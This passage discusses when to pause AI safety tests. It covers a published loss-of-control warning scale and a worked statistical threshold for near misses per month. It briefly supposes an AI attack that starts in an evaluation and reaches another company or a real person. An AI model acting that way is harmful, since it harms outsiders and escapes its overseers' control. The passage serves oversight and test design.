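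Someone also has to decide in advance what result would stop a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 0 means no signs of lost control, level 1 means signs only in research or controlled evaluations, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use. The scale is useful, but because it is based on where a behaviour appears, it could understate an attack that begins in an evaluation and ends inside another company. Levels based on the effect on outsiders would be better for deciding when to stop a test.

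A numerical threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose a laboratory tolerates one near miss per 10,000 runs and makes 20,000 runs a month. At the tolerated rate, it would expect two near misses a month. If it agrees beforehand to pause when it reaches six in a month, it would pause in less than 2% of months at that rate, and in about 93% of months at five times that rate. A single attack that reaches a real person or organisation should be enough to trigger a pause.
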